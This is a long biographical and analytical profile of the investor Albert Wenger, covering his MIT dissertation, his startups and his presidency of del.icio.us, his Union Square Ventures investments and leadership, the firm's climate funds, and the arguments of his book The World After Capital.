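# Albert Wenger: entrepreneur, Union Square Ventures investor and author

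## What did Albert Wenger study, and which companies did he start or run?

Albert Wenger is a German-American investor and writer. He is a partner at Union Square Ventures (USV), a New York firm that invests in young technology companies. Many people know him more for his book, *The World After Capital*, and his blog, Continuations, than for his investments. On the blog he writes about technology, economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Before he became a professional investor, he spent about ten years starting companies, most of them now obscure. For part of that time he was also writing a doctoral thesis on how computers affect firms.

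A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund from outside investors, or limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. The firm's general partners choose the companies and keep part of the profit (commonly about a fifth) when a company sells its shares to the public or finds a buyer. That can take a long time, so a fund usually runs for ten years or more. Most of the companies return little, and the fund depends on a few that grow enormously. An angel investor puts their own money into young companies, normally earlier and in smaller amounts. Wenger has done both kinds of investing. He was an angel investor in Etsy and Tumblr before he joined Union Square Ventures, according to *Albert Wenger*, the firm's current biography of him.

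### Harvard, MIT and a dissertation at weekends

Most of the public information about Wenger's early life comes from short professional biographies, which people tend to write themselves. According to the most detailed, K&L Gates' *Albert Wenger* (2008), Wenger, who was born in 1967, won the German national computer science competition at 18. He then studied economics and computer science at Harvard, graduating summa cum laude. His doctorate at MIT's Sloan School of Management, which he finished in 1999, also combined the two subjects.

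MIT's catalogue lists one adviser for the dissertation, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies information technology. In *Bengt Holmström*, a post on Continuations, Wenger writes that Brynjolfsson chaired the committee and that Bengt Holmström and Birger Wernerfelt were the other advisers. Holmström later shared the Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart for work on contracts and incentives. Wenger was the teaching assistant for Holmström's class on organizations for two years, and says he has drawn on it constantly as a board member. He also recalls that it became increasingly clear to everyone that he was not heading for an academic career.

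In *Self Publishing My Thesis* (2012), Wenger describes passing his general exams in 1996, starting his dissertation, and almost immediately co-founding a company. He ran the company during the week, wrote at weekends and commuted between Boston and New York, an arrangement he wouldn't recommend to anyone. He often thought of giving up, but "the German in me couldn't let go." He never found time to polish the dissertation's three papers enough to submit them to journals. They stayed in MIT's archives until 2012, when he put them online and began writing a summary of each.

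All three papers in *Three essays on the influence of information technology on the organization of firms* (1999) are about what happens to the size and structure of companies when computers make it cheaper to store and move information.

An earlier study of American industries, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, tested whether computers were partly responsible for a shift of business towards smaller firms, and found broad evidence of a link. Wenger thought the effect would vary by sector, because computers influence firm size in several ways. Programmable machinery can make small factories viable, and easier coordination lets a company buy in what it used to make. Both favour smaller firms, as does a greater reliance on skilled people. Information favours larger firms, because a good database of customers or stock is worth more to a chain of a thousand shops than to one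 shop. Wenger therefore expected firm size to fall in manufacturing, where machines and skills matter most, and to rise in retail and services, where information matters most.

He tested this on US Census figures up to 1992, many of which he typed in by hand from printed reports. He writes on Continuations that manufacturing moved towards smaller units while retail and services moved towards larger ones, mostly as he had expected. The role of skilled workers was less clear, because higher skills were associated with larger firms in retail but smaller ones in services.

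Predicting opposite movements in different sectors is a better test than predicting one trend for the whole economy, because a single trend has too many possible causes. But the figures covered whole industries and measured establishments, which are roughly single locations, while the theory is about firms. Wenger later took the growth of the huge drugstore chains as a sign that his trends had continued, but a chain can double in size by opening more shops without its establishments getting any bigger.

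In the same post, Wenger hoped that Brynjolfsson would get a student to redo the work with newer data. Brynjolfsson eventually returned to the question himself, with Jin and Wang, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*. They used Census data on individual firms and found that firms that use more information technology grow larger, in sales even more than in employees, and that the effect is probably causal. This fits Wenger's finding for shops and services but seems to conflict with his finding for factories, although both could be true if manufacturers grew by adding smaller plants.

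**Information technology and hybrid organizations** is the paper Wenger was happiest with and the one closest to his later thinking. It starts from a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in the 1930s, which was why firms exist when people could simply buy and sell each other's work in a market. He answered that using a market has costs. Later economists, including Holmström, explained where some of those costs come from. Wenger's summary of their insight, that firms exist to *reduce* incentives, sounds backwards at first.

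Suppose two freelance programmers each build half of a product and are paid only for their own half. Both will work hard, but neither has much reason to spend a week making the halves fit together. If a company instead hires them on flat salaries, it can tell them to spend that week on the fit, and they lose nothing by agreeing. But they also gain nothing by working late, so the company gets more coordination and less initiative. On this view, bonuses, stock options and performance reviews are attempts to restore some of the motivation that the salary took away.

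Wenger's model turns this into a frontier. Put initiative on one axis of a graph and coordination on the other. The frontier is the line of best possible combinations, where an organization can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. He then works out where the line falls in three situations:

- no information technology;
- centralized technology, such as a mainframe computer at headquarters;
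- networked technology, such as the internet or a company intranet.

He does the exercise twice. In the first round, his baseline, everyone does whatever is best for joint output, so only a lack of information can hold the organization back. In the second round, people put their own benefit first and make less effort when their rewards are weaker.

According to *Information Technology and Hybrid Organizations (Thesis)*, on Continuations, an organization with either mainframes or networks can have more initiative and more coordination together than one with neither. Networks are better than mainframes because they let an organization reach full coordination while keeping much more initiative. These are the "hybrid organizations" of the title, which combine some of the drive of entrepreneurs with some of the order of a bureaucracy. Wenger used Siemens Nixdorf, a German computer maker, as a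 case study of what this means for managers.

Rereading the paper years later, Wenger decided that he had framed it too narrowly. He now saw the three situations as three stages of history: individuals trading in markets, then the big hierarchies of industrial society, then networks replacing the hierarchies. The model only partly supports this attractive reading. A frontier shows which combinations are possible, but not which one people will pick or whether they will pick it inside a company or outside. Better networks make it easier for freelancers to coordinate, but also for a giant company to give its staff more freedom while remaining giant. To predict that hierarchies will give way, Wenger would also need to argue that the first effect is larger.

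**Costly communication.** The last paper is the most abstract. One person observes the state of the world and another has to act on it. If messages were free, the observer would always report everything. Wenger adds three costs: designing a protocol (an agreed system of messages), encoding and decoding what the observer has seen, and transmitting the result. The best protocol is the one for which

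benefit of better-informed action − (design cost + coding cost + transmission cost)

is largest. Often that means saying less. If nearly every day at a factory is normal, the manager can agree to write only when something goes wrong, and silence then carries the message that all is well. This is management by exception, one of three cases in the paper. The other two are the standardization of messages and the choice between central and local decision-making.

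The historian JoAnne Yates had documented how business communication became standardized around the time of the industrial revolution, and treated this as an important innovation in its own right. Wenger wanted to show that standardization could simply follow from a new technology, in this case the telegraph, because a change in the costs of communicating could make standard messages the best choice. In *Costly Communications (Thesis)*, on Continuations, he wishes he had been stronger at mathematics or had found a mathematician to help, and calls the assumptions behind his three cases "fairly ad hoc and restrictive". The paper shows that standardization can arise this way under assumptions he chose for the purpose, but it doesn't show that this is what happened.

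### Five companies

The K&L Gates biography credits Wenger with founding or co-founding five companies. It names only the most recent, and it gives no dates.

The first company on the list is a management consulting firm in Germany. The biography has no other details about it.

The second is a "hosted data analytics company", meaning that it ran its software on its own computers and customers used it over the internet. This is almost certainly W3Health, the startup that repeatedly interrupted his dissertation. Another short biography, NEXT Conference's *Albert Wenger*, supports this by describing the analytics company as a healthcare one. W3Health sold web-based reports and analysis to health plans and groups of doctors to show them where their costs and risks lay. It had been in business since 1997, according to its president, Tom McNamara, in The Wall Street Transcript's *Tom Mcnamara*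 (2001). McNamara had joined in 1999, the year Wenger finished at MIT. A company database at Munich Startup says W3Health raised about €6.8 million and estimates its value in June 2000 at €27–41 million. Such figures are rough, and June 2000 was only a few months after the peak of the dot-com boom. In October 2012 Wenger called the company "now defunct" and said he would tell its story another day.

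The third company is a technology subsidiary for Telebanc, the parent of an early internet bank, Telebank. The online broker E\*Trade agreed to buy Telebanc in June 1999. CNNMoney's *E\*Trade buying TeleBanc* (1999) described the deal as the first online marriage of a bank and a brokerage, and noted that it would need approval from federal regulators. The purchase closed the following January. American Banker's *E-Trade Raises The Curtain On Its Own Internet Bank* reported that Telebank had $5 billion in assets by then, and that E\*Trade combined Telebank's banking products with its own online trading to form E\*Trade Bank. Wenger's subsidiary presumably dates from before the takeover, since it was for Telebanc rather than E\*Trade. If so, it overlapped with both W3Health and the dissertation. It is unclear what became of the subsidiary.

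The fourth company was an early-stage investment firm. USV wrote in *Introducing Albert Wenger*, its announcement that he was joining, that he had run an "incubator" (a firm that houses and helps very young companies), which may be the same firm. USV also wrote that he had been a chief technology officer, but didn't say where.

Wenger founded the fifth, DailyLit, with his wife, Gigi Danziger, then known as Susan Danziger. They were still setting it up when he took his first post at USV. DailyLit sent people books in instalments by email or RSS, a format that lets a program collect new items from a website automatically. Plympton, a publisher of serial fiction, bought DailyLit in February 2013. Becker's 2014 profile, *A New York VC Spotlight*, still listed Wenger as a member of DailyLit's board and included Plympton among his investments.

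Wenger also managed technology projects for companies he had not founded. The 2008 biography names Tacoda, a New York startup that chose which online advertisements to show people based on their browsing habits. It does not describe the projects.

The host of the podcast Story in a Bottle introduced Wenger as "a failed entrepreneur" in the notes to a 2016 interview. Wenger's own account is milder. He says that W3Health is defunct and that running it alongside a doctorate was a bad idea. Becker quotes him to the effect that the hardest part of building a great company is understanding yourself, because most companies take on their founders' strengths and weaknesses. He was speaking about founders in general and does not say he meant himself. "Failed" is too sweeping a description of his five companies, since DailyLit was sold and the fate of several others is unknown. Still, none of the five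 became a large company, and somebody else founded the startup that did most for his reputation.

### President of del.icio.us

That startup was del.icio.us, a website for saving bookmarks. Until then, most people kept their bookmarks in the browser of a single computer. Del.icio.us stored them online, so users could reach them from anywhere. Users could also tag each bookmark with any words they liked. Bookmarks were normally public, so a user could follow a tag such as "taxonomy" and see every page anyone had given that tag.

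Commentators saw this as an important new way for crowds to classify the web, but Joshua Schachter, the programmer who created the site, described a more modest aim. "The goal isn't to classify, it's to remember," he told an interviewer in 2005, according to notes in Batista (2005), *Beth Kanter on Joshua Schachter*.

Schachter had started del.icio.us in 2003 as a sideline to his job at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. On 30 March 2005, Willison (2005) noted on his blog that Schachter had found funding and was now working on the site full time. Schachter's announcement, which Ito (2005) posted in *del.icio.us takes outside funding* on 12 April, named USV as the lead investor, alongside Amazon and several individuals, including Marc Andreessen and Esther Dyson. The investors took a minority stake, which left Schachter in control. He planned to use the money to "put together a team" and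 to make the site faster and more reliable before adding features.

It is unclear when Wenger became president. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Albert Wenger* describes him as president "from founding through the company's sale to Yahoo". The K&L Gates and USV biographies also describe him as president through the sale but give no start date. He cannot have been president from the founding of the website, which was one man's hobby for its first year and a half. "Founding" can only refer to early 2005, when the hobby became a company with investors. Even that may be too early, because in April Schachter was still talking about a team he had yet to put together. Wenger most likely joined in the spring of 2005 or soon after, and so was president for nine months at most. The evidence for this is indirect, and he may have been giving advice before he had a title.

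The biographies give Wenger's title but not his duties. Schachter was the founder, public face and controlling shareholder, and had been the site's programmer. So Wenger, as president, probably handled the business side of the very small company, including hiring, investors and, before long, a sale.

Yahoo bought del.icio.us in December 2005. The site then had about 300,000 users and more than 10 million shared links, according to Fox News' *Yahoo Buys Bookmark Sharing Site Del.icio.us*. In the announcement, which Gruber (2005) reproduced on 9 December, Schachter praised Yahoo's search team for understanding "social systems" and welcomed the chance to join Flickr, a photo-sharing site Yahoo already owned. He planned to move to California to work in Yahoo's search group. Wenger's presidency ended with the sale, and he next worked for del.icio.us's lead investor.

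## How did he rise at Union Square Ventures, and what did he invest in?

After Yahoo bought del.icio.us, Wenger kept helping Union Square Ventures, so it is hard to say exactly when he joined the firm. Its only partners at the time were its founders, Fred Wilson and Brad Burnham, who had each spent more than a decade in venture capital before starting it in 2003.

Wilson's posts on his blog, AVC, imply that Wenger joined the firm in 2006. In *Rebecca Kaden* (2017), a post about a newer partner, he wrote that Wenger became a partner in 2008 after "a two-year stint as a Venture Partner". A venture partner works with a firm on some investments without being a full partner. The firm's own announcement of the appointment is undated, but its place in the Union Square Ventures archive suggests 2007. It comes after the news that Google had bought FeedBurner, around June 2007, and just before a post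 on Clickable, an online advertising company. Wilson also wrote in the announcement that Wenger would join the board of the firm's next investment, which it had not yet revealed. Wenger was on Clickable's board by the following spring, according to K&L Gates, so the archive is probably in the right order.

Both dates can be right, because Wenger was most likely doing the work from 2006 and got the title in mid-2007. Wilson of Union Square Ventures said at the time that the appointment formalized a role Wenger had filled "for a good while already".

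Wenger became a full partner in March 2008. Union Square Ventures named him as a new partner when it announced its second fund, which Feld (2008), in *Congrats to my friends at Union Square Ventures*, dates to that month. The firm had raised $156 million for the fund, and every institutional investor in the first fund had invested again. In *New Fund*, the firm warned of a coming recession and of too many web services competing for the same users' time. It planned to be more selective about young companies and to put some money into more established ones.

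### How the partners decided

Wilson described the partnership in March 2011 in AVC's *My Partners*. By then there were three and a half partners, counting John Buttrick as half because he worked part time. They never voted. They invested in a company only if everyone was completely behind it, and if someone was still uncomfortable after a proper debate, they dropped it and looked for another. After they invested, one partner took the main responsibility for the company, and the entrepreneur usually chose which one.

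Wilson also wrote that the partners didn't use vetoes, but in practice a rule that everyone must agree gives each partner one. The rule helps keep out investments that one partner thinks are foolish. It can also keep out strange ideas that only one partner understands, and in venture capital those are sometimes the best ones. Wilson's answer was that another good deal would always come along.

The money worked in a similar way. After a new partner had worked through one fund, all the partners shared the profits equally. If a fund makes a profit of $100 million and the firm keeps a fifth of it, four equal partners get $5 million each, regardless of which companies each of them found. So a partner loses nothing by spending a week on a colleague's company, but gains little by finding a better one. This is close to the flat salary in Wenger's dissertation, which improves coordination but weakens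 initiative. A firm of four people who like each other can probably accept that. Wilson thought the arrangement would not work in a much larger partnership. He had told the firm's investors so when raising the first fund, and they didn't like it.

All this comes from Wilson, who had good reason to present the firm as harmonious. Still, his account means that "Wenger's investments" is a loose term, because the partners made every investment decision jointly and helped with each other's companies. Wilson mentions, for example, that Wenger had helped Twitter when it kept breaking down.

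### Software for programmers

Burnham had supplied much of the firm's theory of what to invest in, including the phrase "large networks of engaged users". The phrase describes Twitter or Etsy more obviously than it describes a database. Wilson credits Wenger with showing the others that products for programmers, such as MongoDB, Twilio and Stripe, could be networks too. One explanation is that each new user makes such a product a little more useful to the next. Programmers want a database that many people already use, because those people will have written the tools, answered the common questions and trained the people a company might hire.

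Wenger's ability to program also helped. Around 2010, Wilson wrote in *VCs Who Code* that the firm had become much more comfortable with technical risk since Wenger joined full time.

Union Square Ventures invested in **MongoDB** in 2008, when the company was called 10gen. Wenger introduced it on the firm's site in a post that began with how, as a teenager in Germany with an Apple II, he found that people would pay him to write programs. 10gen had set out to build a whole platform for running web applications, but the part programmers wanted was the database, and the company eventually took the database's name. MongoDB first sold shares to the public on Thursday 19 October 2017, as Wenger noted in *Rebecca Kaden* (2017), on Continuations.

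**Twilio** lets programmers add phone calls and text messages to an application with a few lines of code. Union Square Ventures invested in the company in 2009, and Wenger was on its board, according to Becker. Twilio went public in June 2016. In The Information's profile of him, *How Union Square Ventures Knew Venture Capital Had Peaked*, Wenger counted Twilio and MongoDB among his wins.

In 2013, the firm invested in Firebase, which sold app makers a ready-made database that updated every user's phone at once. Google bought the company the next year. Wenger's exact role with Firebase is unclear.

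Foursquare, an app that people used to tell their friends where they were, did not fit this pattern. The firm invested in 2009. Wenger led the investment and joined the board, though Wilson was also involved. For a while Foursquare was one of the most talked-about startups in New York, but its lasting business was selling data about places. In 2020 it merged with Factual, another location-data company.

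Behance, where designers and artists show their work, was a much quicker success. In 2012, Union Square Ventures led its Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital, and Adobe bought the company that December. It is not clear how much of this was Wenger's doing. Behance's co-founder, Scott Belsky, later put money into the firm's funds and often invested alongside it.

In March 2013, Wilson said in *Video Of The Week* that Wenger had had the "hottest hand" at the firm for the past few years. Wilson was praising a colleague, but Twilio and MongoDB later went public, which supports his view. These two successes don't show how well Wenger's investments did on average, because lists of an investor's companies tend to leave out the disappointing ones. Wenger was also on the boards of Clickable, Heyzap and Maptuit, which few people now remember.

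### Etsy

The investment most often associated with Wenger is Etsy, an online marketplace where people sell things they have made. He invested in it as an angel, but the amount is not public. Union Square Ventures had also invested by the time it announced his appointment in mid-2007, when Wilson wrote that Wenger would "continue" to work with him on Etsy.

By Wilson's account, he led the firm's investment in Etsy, though people often credit Wenger. Asked in 2011 how the partners divided up their companies, Wilson replied that on Etsy "i lead he supports". This is the best evidence available, because Wilson was the other person involved and said it well before Etsy's flotation made the credit more valuable. He was also generous to Wenger in the same conversation, crediting him with the lead on Foursquare.

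A smaller disagreement is whether Wenger had a seat on Etsy's board. The 2007 announcement describes him as "on the Board of Etsy", but the K&L Gates biography, from about April 2008, calls him a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote. He may have given up a seat in the months between, or Wilson may have used "on the Board" loosely, since observers read the same papers and attend the same meetings as directors. The biography is more precise, and it lists his full directorships at Clickable and Maptuit separately.

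Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share, which valued the company at about $1.8 billion. The offering raised about $267 million. The shares closed their first day at $30, which raised the company's value to more than $3 billion. Each 1% of Etsy that an early investor still owned was worth about $18 million at the offer price and nearly twice that by the end of the day.

These were still paper gains, because early investors usually have to wait about six months after a flotation before they can sell. By that autumn Etsy was trading below $16. How much Wenger and the firm made depends on how much they owned and when they sold. Even so, Etsy had been tiny when Wenger first invested, and at either price it was the kind of result that can cover the losses from a whole fund of failed investments.

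### The 2016 handover

In June 2016, Wenger and Andy Weissman, who had joined from the New York startup studio Betaworks, became managing partners, taking over the running of the firm from Wilson and Burnham, who had held the role since 2003. Wilson announced the change that month in AVC's *USV 2016*, and Buttrick explained it the same morning in Union Square Ventures' *USV 2016, LP*, though the date sometimes appears as 2017. The change had begun informally a little earlier. In July 2017, AVC's *Succession Planning In Partnerships* described the two as having run the firm for eighteen months, or since about the start of 2016.

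The more revealing change was in the legal terms of the firm's new $175 million fund. Limited partners are choosing a few people to trust with their money, and a key-man provision protects them if those people leave. If the partners named in the provision stop being active, the limited partners get what Buttrick called "a second look" at the fund. In many funds, the firm must then stop making new investments until the limited partners decide what to do.

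The firm's earlier funds had named Wilson and Burnham, but the 2016 fund named Wenger and Weissman. Limited partners in the new fund would have had a special right to reconsider if Wenger and Weissman had left, but not if both founders had retired in 2018. These investors had accepted that their investment now depended on the younger pair.

They had good reason to want the firm to continue as it was. Fortune's *Union Square Ventures raises new fund* (2016) put its overall internal rate of return, a yearly measure of profit, at about 61% through the previous November. Buttrick expected the new fund to back 20 to 23 companies over about three years, and the firm to look after them until 2030 or beyond. It still held four companies from its 2004 fund. Because these commitments last so long, a founder who wants to stop in ten years has to start handing over now.

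Another reason Wilson gave was that he had seen too many founders of venture firms stay too long and keep too much of the profit and control. He insisted he was not retiring, and all five partners would still take part in every investment decision. He compared the change to giving someone else the keys to the car and getting into the back. When a reader asked if he was a back-seat driver, he admitted that he was and that he needed to work on it.

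One of the new managing partners' first big jobs was to find another partner. It took them a year, and in October 2017 they hired Rebecca Kaden from Maveron, a firm that invests in consumer companies.

### Climate

Wenger's largest later project was climate. In *Venture Capital and the Climate Crisis*, he published part of an interview in which he said that the more he looked into the problem, the worse he found it. He was enthusiastic about solar power and wanted much more of it, but expected renewable energy to fall far short of what was needed.

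In January 2021 the firm announced a separate $162 million fund for climate companies. All the partners managed it, but AVC's *USV Climate Fund* (2021) credits Wenger with the post that set out the idea. The fund would back mitigation (cutting emissions or taking greenhouse gases out of the air) and adaptation (coping with effects such as failed harvests). The partners expected the same sort of returns as from any venture fund, because they thought replacing so much of the physical economy would create companies as important as those the internet had created.

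The first specific idea in Union Square Ventures' *USV Climate Fund* was to use satellite images to create "high powered incentives" for looking after forests. Satellites make it cheap to check that trees are still standing, so a landowner's payment can depend on keeping them. The firm invested in SilviaTerra on this basis. The term "high powered incentives" comes from the economics of incentives, which Wenger had helped Holmström teach at MIT.

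Other investments were further from the firm's experience. KrASIA's *4 thoughts on climate tech from Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures* lists Wren, which sells carbon offsets by monthly subscription; Transmutex, a Geneva company that wants to get energy from nuclear waste; and REVOS, which builds electric vehicle infrastructure in India. A second fund, of $200 million, followed in late 2022. Union Square Ventures' *USV 2022 Climate Fund* adds carbon capture, synthetic fuels and flood prediction to the list.

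Venture Capital Journal's *USV raises second climate fund to fuel blistering deal pace* reported 17 climate investments in two years, a faster pace than the seven or so a year that Buttrick had planned for the whole 2016 fund. The firm was also making its usual investments during that time. Wenger told The Information that the firm had probably invested "a little too fast" in 2021, though never at crazy prices. He was talking about the firm in general, but 2021 was also the climate fund's first year.

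Wenger saw the second climate fund as part of a wider movement, describing "a huge amount of capital rotating out of software into climate" in The Information's *Union Square Ventures Doubles Down on Climate With $200 Million Fund*. Union Square Ventures will now make its energy investments from its main fund, according to a February 2026 entry in F4 Fund's investor directory. It is too early to know whether the climate funds will make money, because companies that build physical things grow slowly and the first fund is less than six years old.

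### His position in 2026

In July 2026, Union Square Ventures' biography of Wenger gave his title as "partner", not "managing partner". F4 Fund's entry also lists him and Weissman simply as partners. It is unclear whether Wenger gave up the managing partner role or the firm stopped using the title.

There are signs of a further change. In April 2026 the firm hired Michael Mignano, an investor known for backing consumer AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lightspeed's Mignano Joins Union Square Ventures to Make AI Bets* (2026). By June, the firm's home page opened with the names of Nick Grossman, Kaden, Mignano and Wilson, and the same four were there in November. The list includes Wilson, who had taken a less active role, but neither of the managing partners from 2016.

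This doesn't mean Wenger has left. The names look more like the byline of a short introduction than a list of partners, and they were already there in June, a month before the biography that calls him a partner. He also signed the firm's post about Belsky, together with Weissman and the other four. Mignano's name is on that post, so it probably dates from April 2026 or later. Union Square Ventures' *Welcoming Mike Mignano to the USV Partnership* doesn't mention Wenger's role.

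Like Wilson in 2016, he may be leaving the next fund to younger partners. Its key-man provision would help settle the question, but the terms are not public. Private Equity List's *Union Square Ventures* lists a "USV 2026 Fund" investing in robotics, AI and energy, with an unconfirmed size of $900 million. That would be about five times the size of the 2016 fund, and a big departure for a firm that had always kept its funds small.

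## What does The World After Capital argue, and how was it written?

While choosing investments for Union Square Ventures, Wenger wrote a book about why capital matters less than it used to. He started it before the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, according to the book's *Preface*. In an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The World After Capital*, he said the idea came to him on Market Street in San Francisco, when he realized that digital technology was changing society as profoundly as farming and industry once had.

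Wenger posted drafts as he wrote, over about ten years according to Donnelly's blog post, which is also titled *The World After Capital*. He asked readers to email him comments and to say whether they wanted credit. One of them, Eddie Wharton, suggested a shortcut for people who like to read the conclusions before deciding whether the foundations are worth their time. Wenger had at first grouped human needs into biological, physical and social ones, but he explains in the chapter *Needs* that the boundaries came to seem arbitrary, so he divided them into individual and collective needs instead. He also changed a warning about "the next avian flu" to one about the coronavirus.

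Wenger's finished book, *The World After Capital*, was out by September 2022, when a podcast introduced it as new. There is also an audiobook, though its release date is unclear. The online text now includes depression figures for 2025, so he was still revising it about three years after publication. It is free to read, and Unglue.it, a site for free ebooks, offers it under a Creative Commons licence. People can copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit him and share the result on the same terms.

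While writing the book, Wenger worried on Continuations that it might share the fate of John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. In 1930, Keynes imagined that people would by now be working 15 hours a week. Wenger was most bothered that Keynes had not foreseen the world war that came before the new economy. He feared that his own optimistic future would also arrive only after a catastrophe, most likely from climate change. But it is also a problem for Wenger that the 15-hour week never arrived, because his argument depends on people eventually doing something other than working full time. People in rich countries mostly kept working full time even as they became far richer than they were in 1930.

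### From food to attention

Economists usually call something scarce if its price is above zero. Wenger rejects this definition because it lets an owner make a thing scarce just by charging for it. In the chapter *Scarcity*, he imagines a company called Global Air Ltd that owns the atmosphere and charges people to breathe. Air would then be scarce by the economists' definition, although the amount of it would not have changed.

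Wenger calls something scarce when there is less of it than people need. People need water but only want champagne, so a shortage of champagne doesn't count as scarcity. If there is enough for everyone's needs but making more takes resources, he calls it "sufficient". He reserves "abundant" for things like digital information, where another copy costs nothing.

Wenger then divides history by what people were shortest of. Foragers were short of food. After farming began, about 10,000 years ago, the main shortage was of land. With industry it became capital, by which he means machines, buildings and railways rather than money. He thinks there is now enough capital too, and that the main shortage is of attention.

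Wenger goes through a long list of needs in The World After Capital to show that there is enough capital to meet them. One automated Japanese farm can produce 30,000 heads of lettuce a day. Sixty hours of work bought an American about ten hours of light in 1800 and more than 100,000 hours by 1990. Solar panels on less than 0.1% of the Earth's surface could supply all the energy people use today. These examples show how much modern farms and factories can make but provide little evidence about who gets it.

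The Second World War is better evidence. Wenger argues in The World After Capital that the United States was able to turn half or more of its physical capital over to the war and still meet people's needs. Car production collapsed, for example, and people used public transport. Much of that capital must therefore have been serving wants rather than needs. The war was a real test of this, but in one of the richest countries in the world.

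Wenger defines attention as "time plus intentionality". If you spend two hours with your family but are on your phone, you haven't given them two hours of attention. Nobody can add hours to the day, or go back and use last year's attention differently. In the chapter *Attention*, he argues that people give too little attention to their purpose in life, and that humanity gives too little to threats such as pandemics. He also offers this as a reason why nobody has detected other civilizations. Perhaps they all build up enough capital but run short of attention, and die of something they could have prevented.

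Markets can't fix the shortage, he argues in *Limits of Capitalism*, because the most important things can't have prices. He gives four reasons:

- Another copy of a digital lesson costs nothing, so it should be free, but then nobody earns anything by making it.
- Some events are so rare that nobody knows how to price them.
- New knowledge may be decades away from any product that someone could sell.
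- A price needs several buyers and sellers, and there is no market in spending time with your own children.

His example of the second is a large asteroid. Such impacts happen millions of years apart, so there is no record on which to base a market price for protection, and very few people work on it. His conclusion is right, but a better reason is that even a perfect forecast wouldn't create a market. A company that deflected an asteroid would save people whether or not they had paid, so most would wait for someone else to pay. Economists call this a public good, and the usual solution is for governments to buy it with taxes, which they can do without ending the Industrial Age.

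The economist Luigi Zingales made a related complaint when Wenger appeared on Capitalisn't, the podcast Zingales hosts with the journalist Bethany McLean. In the episode's transcript, published in Chicago Booth Review as *Capitalism in Our Attention Economy* (2022), Zingales said Wenger was mixing up three problems: public goods, uncertainty, and private choices about time. He accepted the first two. One of his students had found that during the Cuban missile crisis, companies based in likely target cities lost more share value than others. But the market as a whole fell by only 2 or 3%, even though nuclear war was close.

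Zingales did not blame markets for the third problem. He said people know what their own time is worth, so if they neglect their children, the failure is theirs. Wenger replied that people aren't really in control of their time, because companies like YouTube collect attention, resell it to advertisers, and design their software to hold people for as long as possible. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because it means attention has a price after all and the problem is that advertisers are paying it.

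If people had more attention to spare, Wenger would like them to put much of it into what he calls the **knowledge loop**, in which someone learns something, uses it to create something new and shares the result for others to learn from. He counts art and music as knowledge. Most people are now in the "job loop", selling their labour to buy things that other people make by selling theirs. Farming fell from 90% of jobs in 1780 to below 3% today, and he wants paid work to shrink in the same way. In 2019 he said paid work could be barely noticeable in a hundred years. On the podcast he was more cautious, and hoped to reduce the market's share of people's attention to 20 or 30%.

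The loop gives people a purpose to replace the one they used to find in their jobs. Wenger also expects humanity to use it to solve the problems that markets neglect. But it doesn't guarantee that people will choose those problems. Someone with a free year might learn the guitar instead of studying the climate.

### Three freedoms

Wenger groups his remedies under three headings. **Economic freedom** means a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. He uses the common figure of $1,000 a month for each adult and less for each child. In a 2019 speech, Union Square Ventures' *Universal Basic Income*, he objected to presenting basic income as compensation for people who lose their jobs to machines. At worst, he said, that makes it sound like a way to keep workers docile while capitalists get richer.

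Wenger argues that a basic income lets people leave a bad job, a bad relationship or a bad city. Those who stay in a job can bargain harder because their employer knows they can leave. In a draft on Continuations, he compares food, clothing and shelter with air. Nobody has to take a job to breathe, and he wants people not to have to take one to meet these other needs either. He also thinks a basic income would shrink the state, since people would buy what they need in ordinary markets and the government wouldn't have to build their housing.

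**Informational freedom** is about who controls computers and what people can do with them. Wenger wants affordable internet access for everyone. In *Informational Freedom* he opposes national firewalls, and in an earlier draft on Continuations he also criticizes internet providers that sell faster access to some sites. He would make patents harder to get, cut back copyright, and offer more prizes for inventions that anyone could then use.

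Wenger's most interesting proposal is a law requiring each big platform to offer an API, which lets other people's programs use its service directly. You could then run software that showed you only the posts you wanted from Facebook. Facebook could charge you for this, but no more than it earns from an average user who sees advertisements. Wenger also objects to two American laws, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because they can make it a crime to write such software without the company's permission. Zingales thought the proposal was the right solution but gave it "zero chance" in Congress, since it would threaten the platforms' whole business.

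McLean was more troubled by Wenger's views on privacy. Wenger believes that technology will one day let someone build a device at home that could destroy the planet, and that everyone else will then have a legitimate interest in knowing what people are building. McLean told him that this part of the book had made her recoil.

**Psychological freedom** is mostly a matter of personal habits. In *Growing Mindfulness*, Wenger recommends whatever works, whether meditation, yoga or running. He does a breathing exercise first thing in the morning and last thing at night, and says it has changed his life profoundly. He also wants schools to stop treating a job as the purpose of education. These proposals fit his argument for economic reform because people with a basic income and more free time could still spend that time being angry on the internet.

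### Is there really enough capital?

After Wenger left the podcast, the hosts discussed his claim about capital. Zingales said a starving child in Biafra would find little consolation in being told that the world has enough land. He thought there was probably enough financial capital in the United States but not in most of Africa, and he doubted there was enough physical capital to give everyone long-lasting healthcare.

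McLean thought Wenger had dismissed money too easily. Wenger asks readers to imagine a Spanish galleon full of gold in a storm, where the sailors need a stronger ship or better knowledge of the weather, and the gold only weighs them down. McLean objected that this was a very specific example. In port, the gold could have paid for a stronger ship. Wenger does accept in the book that people need finance to build things. McLean's deeper point was that whoever controls the money also controls the machines and buildings it pays for, so some people may not have enough of them even if there are enough in total.

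Wenger answers in the chapter *Plan of Attack* that he means capital is sufficient "in aggregate", and he leaves distribution for later. But this is hard to reconcile with his own definition of scarcity, a problem neither host raised. He writes that food is scarce if people are starving because not enough of it has been produced "or made available". By that standard, capital is scarce wherever people can't use it, however much there is elsewhere. His claim is convincing for rich countries, but for the poorest ones it shows only that the world could supply what they lack.

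He also concedes that climate change could soon make capital scarce again. Mexico City may run short of water, and parts of India may need more cooling than they can build. In Thought Economics' *Albert Wenger on The World After Capital*, he called for spending about half of GDP on the climate for five to ten years. He would point out that America did something similar in the Second World War. Still, a country that has to spend half its output on one need has little to spare.

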